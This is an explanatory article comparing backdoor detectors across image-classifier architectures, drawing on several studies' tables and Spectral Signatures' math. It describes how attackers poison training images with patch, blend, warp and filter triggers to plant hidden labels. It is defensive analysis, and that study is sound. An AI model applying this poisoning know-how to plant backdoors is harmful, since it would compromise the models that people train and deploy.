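# Why backdoor detectors perform differently on VGG, ResNet, MobileNet and GoogLeNet

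## What do backdoor detectors look at, and how do these networks differ?

In a backdoor attack, an image classifier learns during training to output a label of the attacker's choosing whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. It still labels ordinary images correctly. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) describes an early example, a street-sign classifier that read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign when the sign had a special sticker on it. Accuracy on unmarked signs dropped by less than 1%, so a buyer who tested the model on ordinary photographs would have had no reason to reject it.

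Backdoor detectors try to pick out the images that carry a trigger or to judge whether a model contains a backdoor. Their results depend a good deal on the network's architecture, the layout of its layers and connections. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image*, ran several detectors against the same attacks on five standard image-recognition networks: VGG-16, ResNet-18, PreActResNet-101, MobileNetV2 and GoogLeNet. Against a simple patch trigger, the detector Spectral Signatures separated poisoned images from clean ones almost perfectly on ResNet-18 but did worse than chance on VGG-16, although the attack itself worked every time on both networks.

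### One image, from trigger to trained model

Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify images containing a trigger, such as a small grid pattern, as "airplane". The attacker pastes the pattern into one corner of a frog photograph, changes the label from "frog" to "airplane", and does the same to other images. The poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, or M/(M+N) for M poisoned images and N clean ones. Huang and colleagues mostly use a rate of 5%, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

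The victim then trains a network on the whole set in the usual way. Training adjusts the weights to bring down a loss, a number that grows as the network's predictions depart from the given labels. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a study of how trigger design affects backdoor attacks, write the loss on a poisoned set as two sums:

$$\theta' = \arg\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(x_i), y_i) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}(F_\theta(\hat{x}_j), \hat{y}_j)$$

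Here F is the network, θ is its weights, and the hats mark triggered images and the attacker's labels. The frog image is in the second sum. Nothing about a frog suggests "airplane", and the other poisoned images show different things, such as ships and dogs, so the network can reduce that sum most easily by responding to the grid, the one thing they share. The first sum keeps the network able to recognize ordinary images.

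The attacker normally can't choose the network's architecture, because the user specifies it. Gu and colleagues point out that this rules out the simplest backdoor, a second network that recognizes the trigger and overrides the first. The attacker instead has to fit a trigger recognizer into the weights of whatever network the user picked, alongside the weights that classify ordinary images. This gives some reason to expect the same backdoor to take different forms in different networks.

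The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of fresh images that the trained model classifies as "airplane" when the grid is added to them. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, the patch trigger had an ASR of 100% on all five networks, while accuracy on clean test images ranged from 84% on MobileNetV2 to 93% on GoogLeNet.

The frog is an example of a dirty-label attack, in which the label visibly doesn't match the image. In a clean-label attack, the attacker puts the trigger on images that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. This is harder because a network can learn "airplane" from the airplane and ignore the trigger. One remedy is to add adversarial noise, a small calculated disturbance that makes the real content less useful for classification. The clean-label attack in these experiments (CL) combines such noise with a patch. Its ASR was at least 90%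 on four of the networks but only 54% on GoogLeNet, so the detectors faced a weaker backdoor there. Clean-label attacks are also less studied. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, found that researchers had tested the vast majority of defenses only against dirty-label attacks.

### The main triggers

The grid in the corner is one of several common triggers:

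- BadNets: a small patch that overwrites the pixels underneath it.
- Blend: a second picture, usually Hello Kitty, mixed into the whole image.
- SIG: a periodic signal, a faint pattern of stripes, laid over the whole image. Its inventors presented it as an attack that needs no false labels.
- WaNet: a slight geometric warp, which moves pixels instead of recoloring them, as *BadPatches* (2025), a paper on backdoors in vision models with many sub-networks, describes it.
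- Style filters: a change in the look of the whole image. Nashville is an Instagram filter, DFST uses a generative network to transfer a style, and Smooth works on the image's spatial frequencies.

A patch trigger is the same on every image, but a warp or filter trigger applies a fixed transformation that changes each image differently.

The WaNet results call for slight caution because Huang and colleagues used a stronger distortion than the attack's designers proposed. The original attack warps images and also changes the training procedure, which an attacker who can only tamper with data cannot do. They kept only the warp, found it too weak to plant a backdoor by itself, and made its grid finer, 32 by 32, to raise the ASR.

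A trigger's size on the image can also be misleading, because a network can evidently learn a backdoor from part of a trigger even when the attacker has changed every pixel. In a test on ResNet-18, the same researchers cut each full-image trigger down to roughly 40% of the picture, restored the original pixels elsewhere, and trained again. The ASR hardly fell, and for some triggers it rose slightly.

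### What each kind of detector reads

The two main kinds of backdoor detector are sample detectors, which score single images as poisoned or clean, and model detectors, which give one verdict on a finished network. A third group of defenses tries to remove backdoors rather than detect them. Detectors of both kinds differ in which part of the network they use, and following the frog through the layers shows what information is available at each one.

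The first layer turns the image's pixels into a set of numbers called activations, and each later layer computes new activations from the previous ones. Papers on backdoor detection usually call the activations just before the final layer hidden features or deep features. In ResNet-18, these are 512 numbers per image. The final linear layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers for each of the ten classes, and these sums are called logits. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability. During training, a loss for each image measures how far the prediction is from the label.

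The prediction depends on the image only through the last hidden features, so a working backdoor must change them. With the grid added, the frog's 512 features must take values that the final layer classifies as "airplane". These values can still differ from those of real airplanes, and feature-based detectors rely on that difference. Activation Clustering looks for separate clusters within a class, and Spectral Signatures looks for outliers along the direction in which the features vary most. *Code for ICLR 2023 Paper "Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns within an Image"*, the repository that accompanies the experiments, uses one extraction step to supply the features for both methods, so if they disagree about a given network, the cause is how they score the features.

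Prediction-based detectors examine the network's final output or the loss computed from it. STRIP lays other images over the suspect one and checks whether the prediction stays unusually steady. Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) tracks each image's training loss over the early epochs (passes through the data), on the assumption that networks fit triggered images faster than clean ones. Huang and colleagues' Cognitive Distillation searches for the smallest part of an image that preserves the network's output, and treats a very small part as suspicious.

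Cognitive Distillation has two versions. CD-L checks that an image's logits stay the same when the image is masked, and CD-F checks the hidden features instead. CD-F uses the same layer as Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures, but it compares an image's features only with those of its masked copy rather than looking for outliers or clusters. For explaining differences between architectures, it therefore has more in common with the methods that perturb an input.

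Frequency, one of the sample detectors in the comparison, does not use the victim's network. It converts an image into its spatial frequencies and passes them to a separate classifier, trained beforehand on artificial triggers. It gives an image the same score whether the victim trains a VGG or a GoogLeNet, because architecture can only affect detectors that use information from the network.

Model detectors use different evidence. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would push any image into that class, and it flags the class if an abnormally small pattern is enough. Other methods, such as the one in *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022), examine the weights. Still others train a second model to tell clean networks from backdoored ones, which raises the question of how that model performs on architectures absent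 from its training set.

### The five networks

All five are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small filters across its input, and each filter produces a channel, a map of where in the image it responded. Pooling shrinks these maps by replacing each group of neighboring values with their maximum or average. The final pooling step reduces each channel to a single number. These numbers are the hidden features, so the width of the last feature layer is the number of channels that reach the final pooling step.

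VGG-16 has the simplest structure of the four. In *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, Simonyan and Zisserman (2014) stacked 3-by-3-pixel filters in networks of 16 to 19 weight layers, with each layer feeding only the next. The original VGG-16 has 13 convolutional layers, five max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers, according to the review *Applications of Artificial Neural Networks in Microorganism Image Analysis* (2021). Versions for CIFAR-10 commonly keep the convolutional and pooling layers but replace the three fully connected layers with a single small one, so they lack the 4,096 features that the original computes before its last layer.

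ResNet adds skip connections, which carry each block's input x unchanged around the block's layers and add it to their output. If the layers compute F(x), the block outputs F(x) + x. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015) notes that the addition requires no extra parameters. A skip connection needs a small layer of its own only where the block changes the size of its input. ResNet-18 has eight such blocks with two convolutions each.

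PreActResNet-101 uses the revised design from *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (2016). It applies normalization and the nonlinear step before each convolution, whereas ResNet-18 applies them after. It is also far deeper, with 33 blocks of three convolutions each.

MobileNetV2 saves computation by splitting the convolution into two steps. An ordinary 3-by-3 convolution from 100 channels to 100 channels needs 9 × 100 × 100 = 90,000 weights. A depthwise-separable convolution first filters each channel separately, using 900 weights, and then mixes the channels at each position with a 1-by-1 convolution, using another 10,000, for a total of 10,900. MobileNetV2 also has skip connections, which comparisons between ResNets and other networks can overlook.

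Each Inception block in GoogLeNet sends its input through four parallel branches with different filter sizes and concatenates their output channels. In the last block, the branches contribute 384, 384, 128 and 128 channels, for a total of 1,024.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 versions of the five networks from hou-yz's *Train & Pruning with PyTorch*, a public code collection that adapts a popular set of CIFAR models. Huang and colleagues' implementations may differ in some details. The counts exclude convolutions on shortcut connections.

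| Network | Layout | Depth | Last pooling step | Width of last features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | Plain stack | 13 convolutions | Maximum over 2×2 positions | 512 |
| ResNet-18 | Skip connections | 17 convolutions | Average over 4×4 | 512 |
| PreActResNet-101 | Skip connections, normalization first | 100 convolutions | Average over 4×4 | 2,048 |
| MobileNetV2 | Depthwise-separable convolutions, skip connections | 53 convolutions | Average over 4×4 | 1,280 |
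| GoogLeNet | Four parallel branches per block | 1 convolution, then 9 Inception blocks | Average over 8×8 | 1,024 |

All five CIFAR versions use batch normalization, which rescales each channel by its mean and spread so that values stay in a similar range from layer to layer. This includes VGG, although the original VGG predates the technique. The position of batch normalization within the block differs between the networks.

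The differences in the pooling column can change the size of the feature that a local response produces. If a filter responds strongly to the grid in one corner and nowhere else, a maximum passes that response on at full strength. An average over 16 positions divides it by 16, and GoogLeNet's average over 64 positions divides it by 64. Later layers can compensate with larger weights, so the division does not mean that GoogLeNet loses the trigger.

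In this code, PreActResNet-101 is the only one of the five networks whose hidden features can be negative. It pools the raw sum from its final block, while the other four set negative values to zero just before pooling.

Width alone does not explain why detectors perform differently, since VGG-16 and ResNet-18 both have 512 features, yet Spectral Signatures gives opposite results on them. These two networks also differ in skip connections, final pooling and number of layers. Comparing the five networks in the table can show that architecture matters, but they differ in so many ways that the comparison is a poor way to find out which part matters.

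### How researchers score a detector

Take ten images, two of them poisoned. A sample detector gives each one a suspicion score. Sorted from most to least suspicious, they come out like this, with P for poisoned and C for clean:

P C C P C C C C C C

The defender has to pick a threshold to act on the scores. Flagging the top four images catches both poisoned ones, a true positive rate of 100%, but flags two of the eight clean ones, a false positive rate of 25%. Flagging only the top image gives a true positive rate of 50% and a false positive rate of 0%. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve.

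AUROC is also the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. The two poisoned and eight clean images in the example form 16 pairs. The first poisoned image scores higher than all eight clean ones and the second scores higher than six, so the AUROC is 14/16, or 87.5%. Random scores would give 50% on average.

If the list is reversed, the poisoned image scores higher in only two of the 16 pairs, and the AUROC is 12.5%. The score carries as much information as before, but it ranks the samples backwards. This happens in practice. As the opening paragraphs noted, Spectral Signatures has an AUROC of 21.4% on VGG-16, against 99.5% on ResNet-18. Flipping the sign of the score would turn 21.4% into 78.6%, but a defender who does not know which images are poisoned cannot tell that the sign needs flipping. Trusting the backward score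 is worse than doing nothing. In the reversed list, the five most suspicious images are all clean, so removing them raises the poisoning rate from 20% to 40%.

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how precise a detector's flags are as it catches more of the poisoned images. Recall is the true positive rate, and precision is the share of flagged images that are poisoned. A common way to compute the area is to go down the list and average the precision at each poisoned image. In the original order, the precision is 1/1 at the first poisoned image and 2/4 at the second, for an AUPRC of 75%. Random guessing scores roughly the poisoning rate instead of 50%, so the baseline is 20% here and 5% in the experiments of Huang and colleagues.

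AUROC and AUPRC can differ widely when so few images are poisoned, because even a low false positive rate can flag many clean images. On VGG-16 with the patch trigger, STRIP has an AUROC of 94.8% and an AUPRC of 37.1%. CIFAR-10 at a 5% poisoning rate contains 47,500 clean images, so a false positive rate of 5% flags 2,375 clean images, compared with 2,500 poisoned images in the whole dataset.

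## How much do a detector's scores change with the architecture?

Some detectors score about the same on every network, while others go from nearly perfect to worse than guessing. When Huang and colleagues switched from ResNet-18 to VGG-16, the average AUROC of Spectral Signatures fell from 92% to 35%, but STRIP's fell only from 80% to 77%. Two later studies compared other pairs of networks and also found large differences, though not always in the same direction. The differences also affect some detectors that use the network's output or loss rather than its hidden features.

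### Five networks and eleven attacks

The 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues covers 11 attacks on CIFAR-10, each at a poisoning rate of 5% and on five networks, for a total of 55 backdoored models. Eight of the attacks use the triggers described above. Of the other three, Trojan adds a watermark patch, Dynamic uses a generator to change a few pixels differently in each image, and FC spreads optimized noise over the whole image.

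The researchers trained all five networks on the same 60-epoch schedule. They left out data augmentation, the random changes to training images that usually help a network generalize, because it can weaken a backdoor. They used a sixth architecture, EfficientNet-b0, only on a subset of ImageNet, so the CIFAR-10 results don't include it.

BadNets gives the cleanest comparison: with an ASR of 100% on every network, a weak backdoor can't be the reason for a low score. These are the AUROC values (%) on the training images:

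| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | PreActResNet-101 | GoogLeNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Clustering | 64.4 | 100.0 | 91.4 | 45.1 | 87.1 |
| Spectral Signatures | 21.4 | 99.5 | 67.4 | 99.6 | 26.5 |
| STRIP | 94.8 | 98.7 | 98.2 | 98.7 | 99.1 |
| ABL | 88.3 | 85.9 | 72.7 | 83.6 | 97.7 |
| CD-L | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 74.1 | 96.3 |
| CD-F | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 67.7 | 81.9 |

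Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures struggle on different networks, even though both use the same hidden features. On PreActResNet-101, Spectral Signatures is nearly perfect and Activation Clustering is slightly worse than chance. On GoogLeNet, Activation Clustering does fairly well and Spectral Signatures does badly. So the poisoned images must leave some trace in the features of both networks, and whether a detector finds that trace depends on what the detector measures.

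STRIP's scores stay within a range of about four points across the five networks. Cognitive Distillation's scores vary more. Both versions are close to perfect on VGG-16 and ResNet-18, but on PreActResNet-101 CD-L drops to 74.1% and CD-F to 67.7%.

### Averages, and what they hide

The next table averages each detector's AUROC over all 11 attacks. These averages are plain means of the per-attack scores reported by Huang and colleagues, and do not appear in their paper. The last two columns measure the effect of architecture in two ways. "Gap in averages" is the difference between the highest and lowest of the five averages. "Typical gap per attack" is the difference between the best and worst network on each attack, averaged over the 11 attacks.

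| Detector | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | PreActResNet-101 | GoogLeNet | Gap in averages | Typical gap per attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Clustering | 57.3 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 94.0 | 38.1 | 48.1 |
| Spectral Signatures | 34.8 | 92.3 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 63.6 | 57.5 | 63.6 |
| STRIP | 77.1 | 79.9 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 80.3 | 4.2 | 12.7 |
| ABL | 86.4 | 82.6 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 86.8 | 5.2 | 17.4 |
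| CD-L | 95.9 | 99.1 | 96.6 | 90.3 | 95.8 | 8.8 | 12.7 |
| CD-F | 92.9 | 95.6 | 89.6 | 85.4 | 90.0 | 10.2 | 17.9 |

The scores of the two detectors that search hidden features for outliers or clusters vary far more across architectures than those of the other detectors. CD-F reads the same layer, but its average scores differ by only about 10 points, so reading that layer is evidently not enough to make a detector's scores change greatly with the architecture.

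STRIP's gap rises from 4 points to 13 in the last column because the network on which it does badly changes from attack to attack, and these differences cancel in the average. Its average of about 80% on every network therefore makes its performance on a particular attack and network look more predictable than it is. STRIP's 13-point gap is still much smaller than those of Activation Clustering (48 points) and Spectral Signatures (64 points).

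The largest difference is for the DFST attack, on which Spectral Signatures scores 98.7% with ResNet-18 and 6.7% with VGG-16. On VGG-16 it scores below 50% for 10 of the 11 attacks, so its backward ranking there is not limited to BadNets.

Spectral Signatures averages 63.6% on GoogLeNet, but this is misleading because none of its 11 scores is close to the average. It scores above 94% against five attacks (DFST, FC, Nashville, Smooth and WaNet) and below 44% against the other six (BadNets, Blend, CL, Dynamic, SIG and Trojan).

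The detectors that use predictions or loss have some bad combinations too:

- ABL against WaNet ranges from 37.7% on PreActResNet-101 to 71.0% on MobileNetV2.
- ABL against Nashville ranges from 54.0% on ResNet-18 to 86.9% on PreActResNet-101.
- CD-L against Blend ranges from 73.7% on GoogLeNet to 99.9% on ResNet-18.
- STRIP against Smooth ranges from 38.9% on GoogLeNet to 70.1% on ResNet-18.

A detector's scores can also vary little between architectures because it fails on all of them. Spectral Signatures varies by only 12 points against the clean-label attack CL, with scores between 34% and 47% on the five networks. STRIP scores between 49% and 57% against Nashville, which is close to guessing on every network.

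Huang and colleagues note that the performance of Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures varies between models facing the same attack, but their main results table averages over the networks, and the per-network scores are in an appendix. In the main table, Spectral Signatures has an AUROC of 62.9% against BadNets, which is the average of two near-perfect scores, one middling score and two very poor ones. A reader could easily mistake this average for a property of the detector alone.

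### The pattern is different on traffic signs and test images

The same study also ran BadNets on GTSRB, a set of 39,209 photographs of German traffic signs in 43 classes, using the same five networks. On this dataset, Activation Clustering's scores vary the least. It scores at least 99.4% on four networks and 93.0% on PreActResNet-101, compared with only 45.1% on that network with CIFAR-10.

ABL, which looked stable on CIFAR-10, ranges from 39.9% on PreActResNet-101 to 97.6% on GoogLeNet. STRIP ranges from 39.1% to 72.7%. Spectral Signatures still varies, but by 27 points instead of 78. CD-L stays above 97% throughout. The attack success rate was again 100% on every network, so the backdoors were working.

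This result covers one attack on one dataset, so it doesn't outweigh the results for 11 attacks on CIFAR-10. It does show that a detector's sensitivity to architecture doesn't depend only on whether it uses hidden features. The data also affects which detectors are sensitive and by how much.

Results on the 200-class ImageNet subset call for similar caution. Against BadNets, Spectral Signatures scores 99.8% on ResNet-18 and 99.6% on EfficientNet-b0, while ABL drops from 94.1% to 72.8%. But this comparison covers only two networks, so it was less likely to include one on which Spectral Signatures fails.

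All of these results are for training images, which a defender screens to clean a dataset. Detectors can also screen new images after training, and Huang and colleagues scored test images separately. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need a label for each image, so for the test images they used the model's predicted label.

On ResNet-18, Spectral Signatures scored much lower on test images than on training images. Its average over all 11 attacks fell from 92.3% to 59.5%, and its score against BadNets fell from 99.5% to 10.7%. On PreActResNet-101, however, it scored 97.9% against BadNets on test images. ResNet-18 still had the highest average of the five networks on test images, but all five averages were low.

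Activation Clustering averaged 87.7% on ResNet-18 and roughly 52% on PreActResNet-101. So architecture still affects scores on test images, but a score measured on training images may be a poor predictor of how well the same detector would work as a filter on the same network.

### PreActResNet-18 against VGG19-BN

A second comparison, *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, December 2023), tested nine detectors on PreActResNet-18 and VGG19-BN (a 19-layer VGG with batch normalization). One of the nine, AGPD, is the paper's own method. It examines the direction in which small changes to an image's activations would raise the score of its labeled class.

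Their setup differs from the first study's. They poisoned 10% of the training set in most attacks and 5% in the clean-label ones, and allowed each detector ten known clean images per class. They reported true and false positive rates at a chosen threshold rather than AUROC, so a change in these rates between networks can mean either that a detector ranks images worse or that its threshold no longer fits.

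Two of the detectors in the table are new here and use hidden features. Beatrix looks at Gram matrices, which record how strongly different activations occur together. SCAn splits an image's features into a part that reflects its class and a part that reflects ordinary variation within the class. ASSET, like ABL, relies on the loss. The table shows average true positive rate / false positive rate (%) over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10:

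| Detector | Main evidence | PreActResNet-18 | VGG19-BN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Clustering | Hidden features | 6.6 / 1.9 | 17.9 / 10.3 |
| Beatrix | Hidden features | 23.9 / 8.6 | 44.6 / 6.5 |
| SCAn | Hidden features | 72.8 / 0.6 | 52.8 / 0.3 |
| Spectral Signatures | Hidden features | 10.7 / 2.6 | 16.9 / 2.2 |
| STRIP | Predictions | 51.2 / 10.7 | 49.4 / 11.1 |
| Cognitive Distillation | Output on masked images | 76.8 / 32.2 | 79.9 / 58.0 |
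| ABL | Loss | 43.5 / 7.1 | 38.6 / 7.6 |
| ASSET | Loss | 20.3 / 34.6 | 17.8 / 13.5 |
| AGPD | Gradients of activations | 96.7 / 0.2 | 96.5 / 1.9 |

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the architecture strongly affects detectors based on activations. Beatrix's true positive rate is 20.78 percentage points higher on VGG19-BN, while SCAn's is about 20 points lower. These opposite changes suggest that VGG19-BN does more than make poisoned images harder to detect from hidden features, which should have lowered both rates.

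Detection rates for individual attacks vary even more. Beatrix detected none of the images poisoned with SIG on PreActResNet-18 but all of them on VGG19-BN, while its detection rate for BadNets fell from 87.2% to 52.9%. SCAn detected 87.4% of WaNet images on PreActResNet-18 and none on VGG19-BN. Its rate for Input-Aware, an attack that generates a separate trigger for each image, fell from 99.2% to 65.0%.

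SCAn's result for WaNet reverses on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes and slightly larger images. With the same architectures and type of attack as before, SCAn scores 62.7% on PreActResNet-18 and 99.9% on VGG19-BN. A claim such as "SCAn fails against WaNet on VGG" would therefore be too broad.

Spectral Signatures also does slightly better on VGG19-BN than on PreActResNet-18, despite its very poor scores on VGG-16 in the first study. On VGG19-BN it found 28% to 30% of the poisoned images in six attacks, with almost no false positives. About 30% seems to be the most it can find in this setup, since its best results on both networks stop there. The two studies used different VGGs, different ResNets and different poisoning rates, so they don't directly contradict each other, but the first study isn't enough to conclude that VGG networks in general defeat Spectral Signatures.

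STRIP's average again changes little. Its largest change on CIFAR-10 is about 14 points, against the Blend attack. The exception is on Tiny ImageNet, where its true positive rate against LF, a trigger made of low-frequency noise, drops from 86.0% to 21.1%.

Cognitive Distillation's true positive rate rises by three points on VGG19-BN, but its false positive rate climbs from 32% to 58%. On that network, it flagged 99.9% of both poisoned and clean images against the Blend attack, and almost no images against LF. These rates depend on the chosen threshold, and the detector's scores could separate poisoned from clean images better than the rates suggest.

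Activation Clustering's low scores probably have little to do with architecture. Yuan and colleagues suspect that the high poisoning rate is the cause. At a 10% rate, the target class contains about as many poisoned images as clean ones, but the method usually relies on the poisoned images forming the smaller cluster. On PreActResNet-18, Activation Clustering detected nothing in 10 of the 12 attacks, so its scores could hardly be lower on another architecture.

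A more serious problem is that the paper lists the same clean accuracy and attack success rate, to two decimal places, for VGG19-BN and PreActResNet-18 under every attack. Two different architectures would not produce 20 identical pairs of numbers, so the VGG19-BN figures are almost certainly copied from PreActResNet-18. It is therefore unclear how well the attacks worked on VGG19-BN, and some of the differences between detectors could come from backdoors of unequal strength.

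That possibility matters most for WaNet. *TARE* (2026), a study of how much backdoor defenses reduce accuracy, trained VGG19-BN on CIFAR-10 with WaNet at 10% poisoning and five random seeds. Accuracy ranged from 71.8% to 87.9% across seeds, compared with 89.4% for models trained the same way without poison. A single VGG19-BN model trained with WaNet may therefore be unusually damaged. Only repeated training runs could show whether the architecture caused SCAn's drop from 87.4% to zero.

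### Two ResNets that differ in one design choice

ASSET did much worse on PreActResNet-18 than its inventors had reported, so Yuan and colleagues also repeated six attacks on ResNet-18, the network the inventors recommended. The two networks have nearly the same layout, differing mainly in the order of operations within each block.

| Attack | ASSET on PreActResNet-18, TPR / FPR (%) | ASSET on ResNet-18, TPR / FPR (%) |
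| --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | 3.2 / 47.7 | 90.7 / 0.2 |
| Blend | 3.7 / 12.7 | 99.9 / 9.4 |
| TaCT | 7.7 / 59.9 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Adap-Blend | 97.2 / 39.5 | 54.6 / 38.9 |
| WaNet | 0.6 / 1.2 | 1.9 / 1.7 |
| Input-Aware | 2.8 / 60.1 | 0.3 / 0.2 |

ASSET goes from nearly useless to very good at detecting BadNets, Blend and TaCT, but gets worse at detecting Adap-Blend. TaCT is an attack whose trigger works only on images from certain classes. Adap-Blend is a version of Blend designed to give poisoned and clean images similar hidden features.

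This is one of the clearest examples of a loss-based detector depending on the architecture, even though the networks are much more alike than VGG-16 and ResNet-18. ASSET's default settings may simply suit the network it was developed on, so the example doesn't prove that this order is responsible.

### ResNet-18 against MobileNetV2

The third comparison comes from *Prompting the Unseen* (2024), which introduces a model detector called BProm and uses several sample detectors as baselines. It covers ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2, which are also in the first study. On CIFAR-10, most attacks poisoned only 150 training images (0.3%), compared with 2,500 in the first study. The ASR was still at least 98% on both networks.

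The table gives the AUROC (%) for the two simplest attacks:

| Detector | BadNets, ResNet-18 | BadNets, MobileNetV2 | Blend, ResNet-18 | Blend, MobileNetV2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activation Clustering | 99.9 | 36.4 | 99.2 | 39.8 |
| Spectral Signatures | 92.9 | 43.9 | 92.1 | 42.8 |
| SCAn | 98.5 | 99.1 | 98.3 | 92.1 |
| STRIP | 93.7 | 73.9 | 83.4 | 83.3 |
| Frequency | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.6 | 99.6 |

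These results support part of the first study. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures do well on ResNet-18 and much worse on MobileNetV2, even with different code and far fewer poisoned images. Activation Clustering's score against BadNets drops by 64 points here, compared with 9 in the first study, and the lower poisoning rate may be one reason.

SCAn is stable in this comparison, although it uses hidden features and was unstable in the tests by Yuan and colleagues. STRIP, which uses predictions, varies more. On MobileNetV2, it loses 20 points against BadNets but gains 44 against Trojan, from 51.7% to 95.7%.

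The Frequency detector doesn't use the victim's network, so its scores should be the same for both architectures, but they change by 6 points against Blend and by 10 against Adap-Blend. Something other than architecture must therefore differ between the two sets of experiments, perhaps the choice of images to poison. This makes differences of up to about 10 points in this study hard to interpret, but it can't account for drops of 50 or 60 points.

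WaNet is best left out of the comparison because most detectors' ResNet-18 results against it are identical to their results against another attack, BPP, which looks like a copying error.

The same paper also reports results on Tiny ImageNet, where Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures score between 48% and 51% against BadNets on both networks. Architecture makes no difference to these two detectors' scores because neither detector works. SCAn scores about 98% on both networks.

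### More recent tests

Papers from 2025 and 2026 still test new defenses on several architectures, but their results often do not show how well the detection step ranks images. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) reports that its defense lowers the ASR of BadNets from 95.0% to 0.0% on VGG-16 and from 90.5% to 1.7% on MobileNetV2. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) tests HARVEY, a method that isolates poisoned images, on VGG11, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, and also reports accuracy and ASR.

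Neither paper's architecture test shows whether older detectors such as Spectral Signatures are as erratic as the 2023 results suggest. The ASR after a defense depends on both how well the defense found the poisoned images and how well it then used that to produce a clean model. A defense can remove the backdoor even if it misses some poisoned images or discards many clean ones, so a low ASR on two networks does not imply that the defense's detector is equally accurate on both.

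## Why do detectors that search hidden features vary so much?

A detector that searches a network's hidden features can miss a backdoor even when the backdoor leaves a clear trace in them. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering only work if, at the layer they use, the gap between poisoned and clean features is large compared with the ordinary differences among clean images of the same class. The relative size of this gap and the layers where it appears can both change with the architecture, and the two methods can disagree when the gap is borderline.

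### Spectral Signatures, step by step

Suppose the attacker from the earlier example has added the grid to 2,500 images of frogs, ships and other things and relabeled them "airplane". The class now holds these images and 5,000 real airplanes. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, train a network on the poisoned data and then process every class in four steps:

1. Average the hidden features of all images in the class, and subtract this average from each image's features.
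2. Find the direction in which the centered features vary most. This is the top right singular vector v of the matrix that has one image's centered features in each row.
3. Project each image's centered features onto v and square the result. The square is the image's suspicion score.
4. Remove the highest-scoring images and train a new network on the rest. The number to remove is 1.5 times the defender's upper estimate of the number of poisoned images.

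Squaring is necessary because a singular vector has no fixed sign, so the poisoned images could lie at either end of the direction.

The method depends on the network to amplify the trigger. When Tran and colleagues tried it on raw pixels, it failed because photographs differ too much from each other for a small trigger to stand out.

### When does the top direction point to the poison?

Let e be the share of the class that is poisoned, and let D be the vector from the average clean features to the average poisoned features. The average of the whole class lies between the two groups, at a distance of e|D| from the clean average and (1 − e)|D| from the poisoned one. The covariance matrix of the class, which gives the variance in every direction, is

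$$\Sigma = (1-e)\,\Sigma_{\text{clean}} + e\,\Sigma_{\text{poisoned}} + e(1-e)\,DD^{\top}$$

The term with D is the variance that the gap adds, and all of it is in the direction of the gap. The other terms are the average variance within the two groups.

Step 2 picks the direction with the most variance. In the simplest case, the gap is at right angles to the main clean variation. The top direction then points along the gap only if the within-group variance along the gap, plus e(1 − e)|D|², exceeds the variance in every other direction. In real features, the gap can overlap with clean variation, and the top direction can be a mixture of the two.

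In the airplane class, e is 1/3, so e(1 − e) is 2/9. If the gap between the poisoned and clean images has a length of 3, it adds 9 × 2/9 = 2.0 to the variance in that direction. If the variance within each group adds another 0.5, the total is 2.5. When the class has a variance of at most 1 in any other direction, the top direction separates the poisoned images from the clean ones. But if real airplanes have a variance of 4 in some direction, perhaps because some are in the sky and others on a runway, that becomes the top direction, even though the poisoned images are just as far from the clean ones.

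The number of poisoned images also matters. If the attacker poisons only 150 images, as in some of the experiments above, the same gap adds just 0.25. The gap would have to be almost three times as long to add 2.0.

Tran and colleagues trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and reported the singular values of two classes before and after poisoning, and how far the poison shifted each class average. These figures allow a rough check of the formula on a real network. The table converts them into variances, assuming 500 poisoned images among 5,500, as in the paper's plots.

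| Poisoned class | Largest variance before poisoning | Variance added by the gap | Largest variance after poisoning | Second largest after poisoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Birds, with triggered airplanes | 285 | 384 | 473 | 265 |
| Cats, with triggered cars | 207 | 539 | 645 | 193 |

In both classes, the gap adds more variance than the clean images had in any direction. The second-largest variance after poisoning is close to the largest before it, as expected if poisoning created a new top direction and the old one became second.

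The paper also proves that if neither group's variance exceeds σ² in any direction, and |D|² is at least 6σ²/e, then a threshold along the top direction misplaces less than a fraction e of each group. The detector can still work well on a network that falls far short of this condition. In the bird class, |D|² is only about a quarter of the required value, but with 500 poisoned images the method never left more than seven of them in the data.

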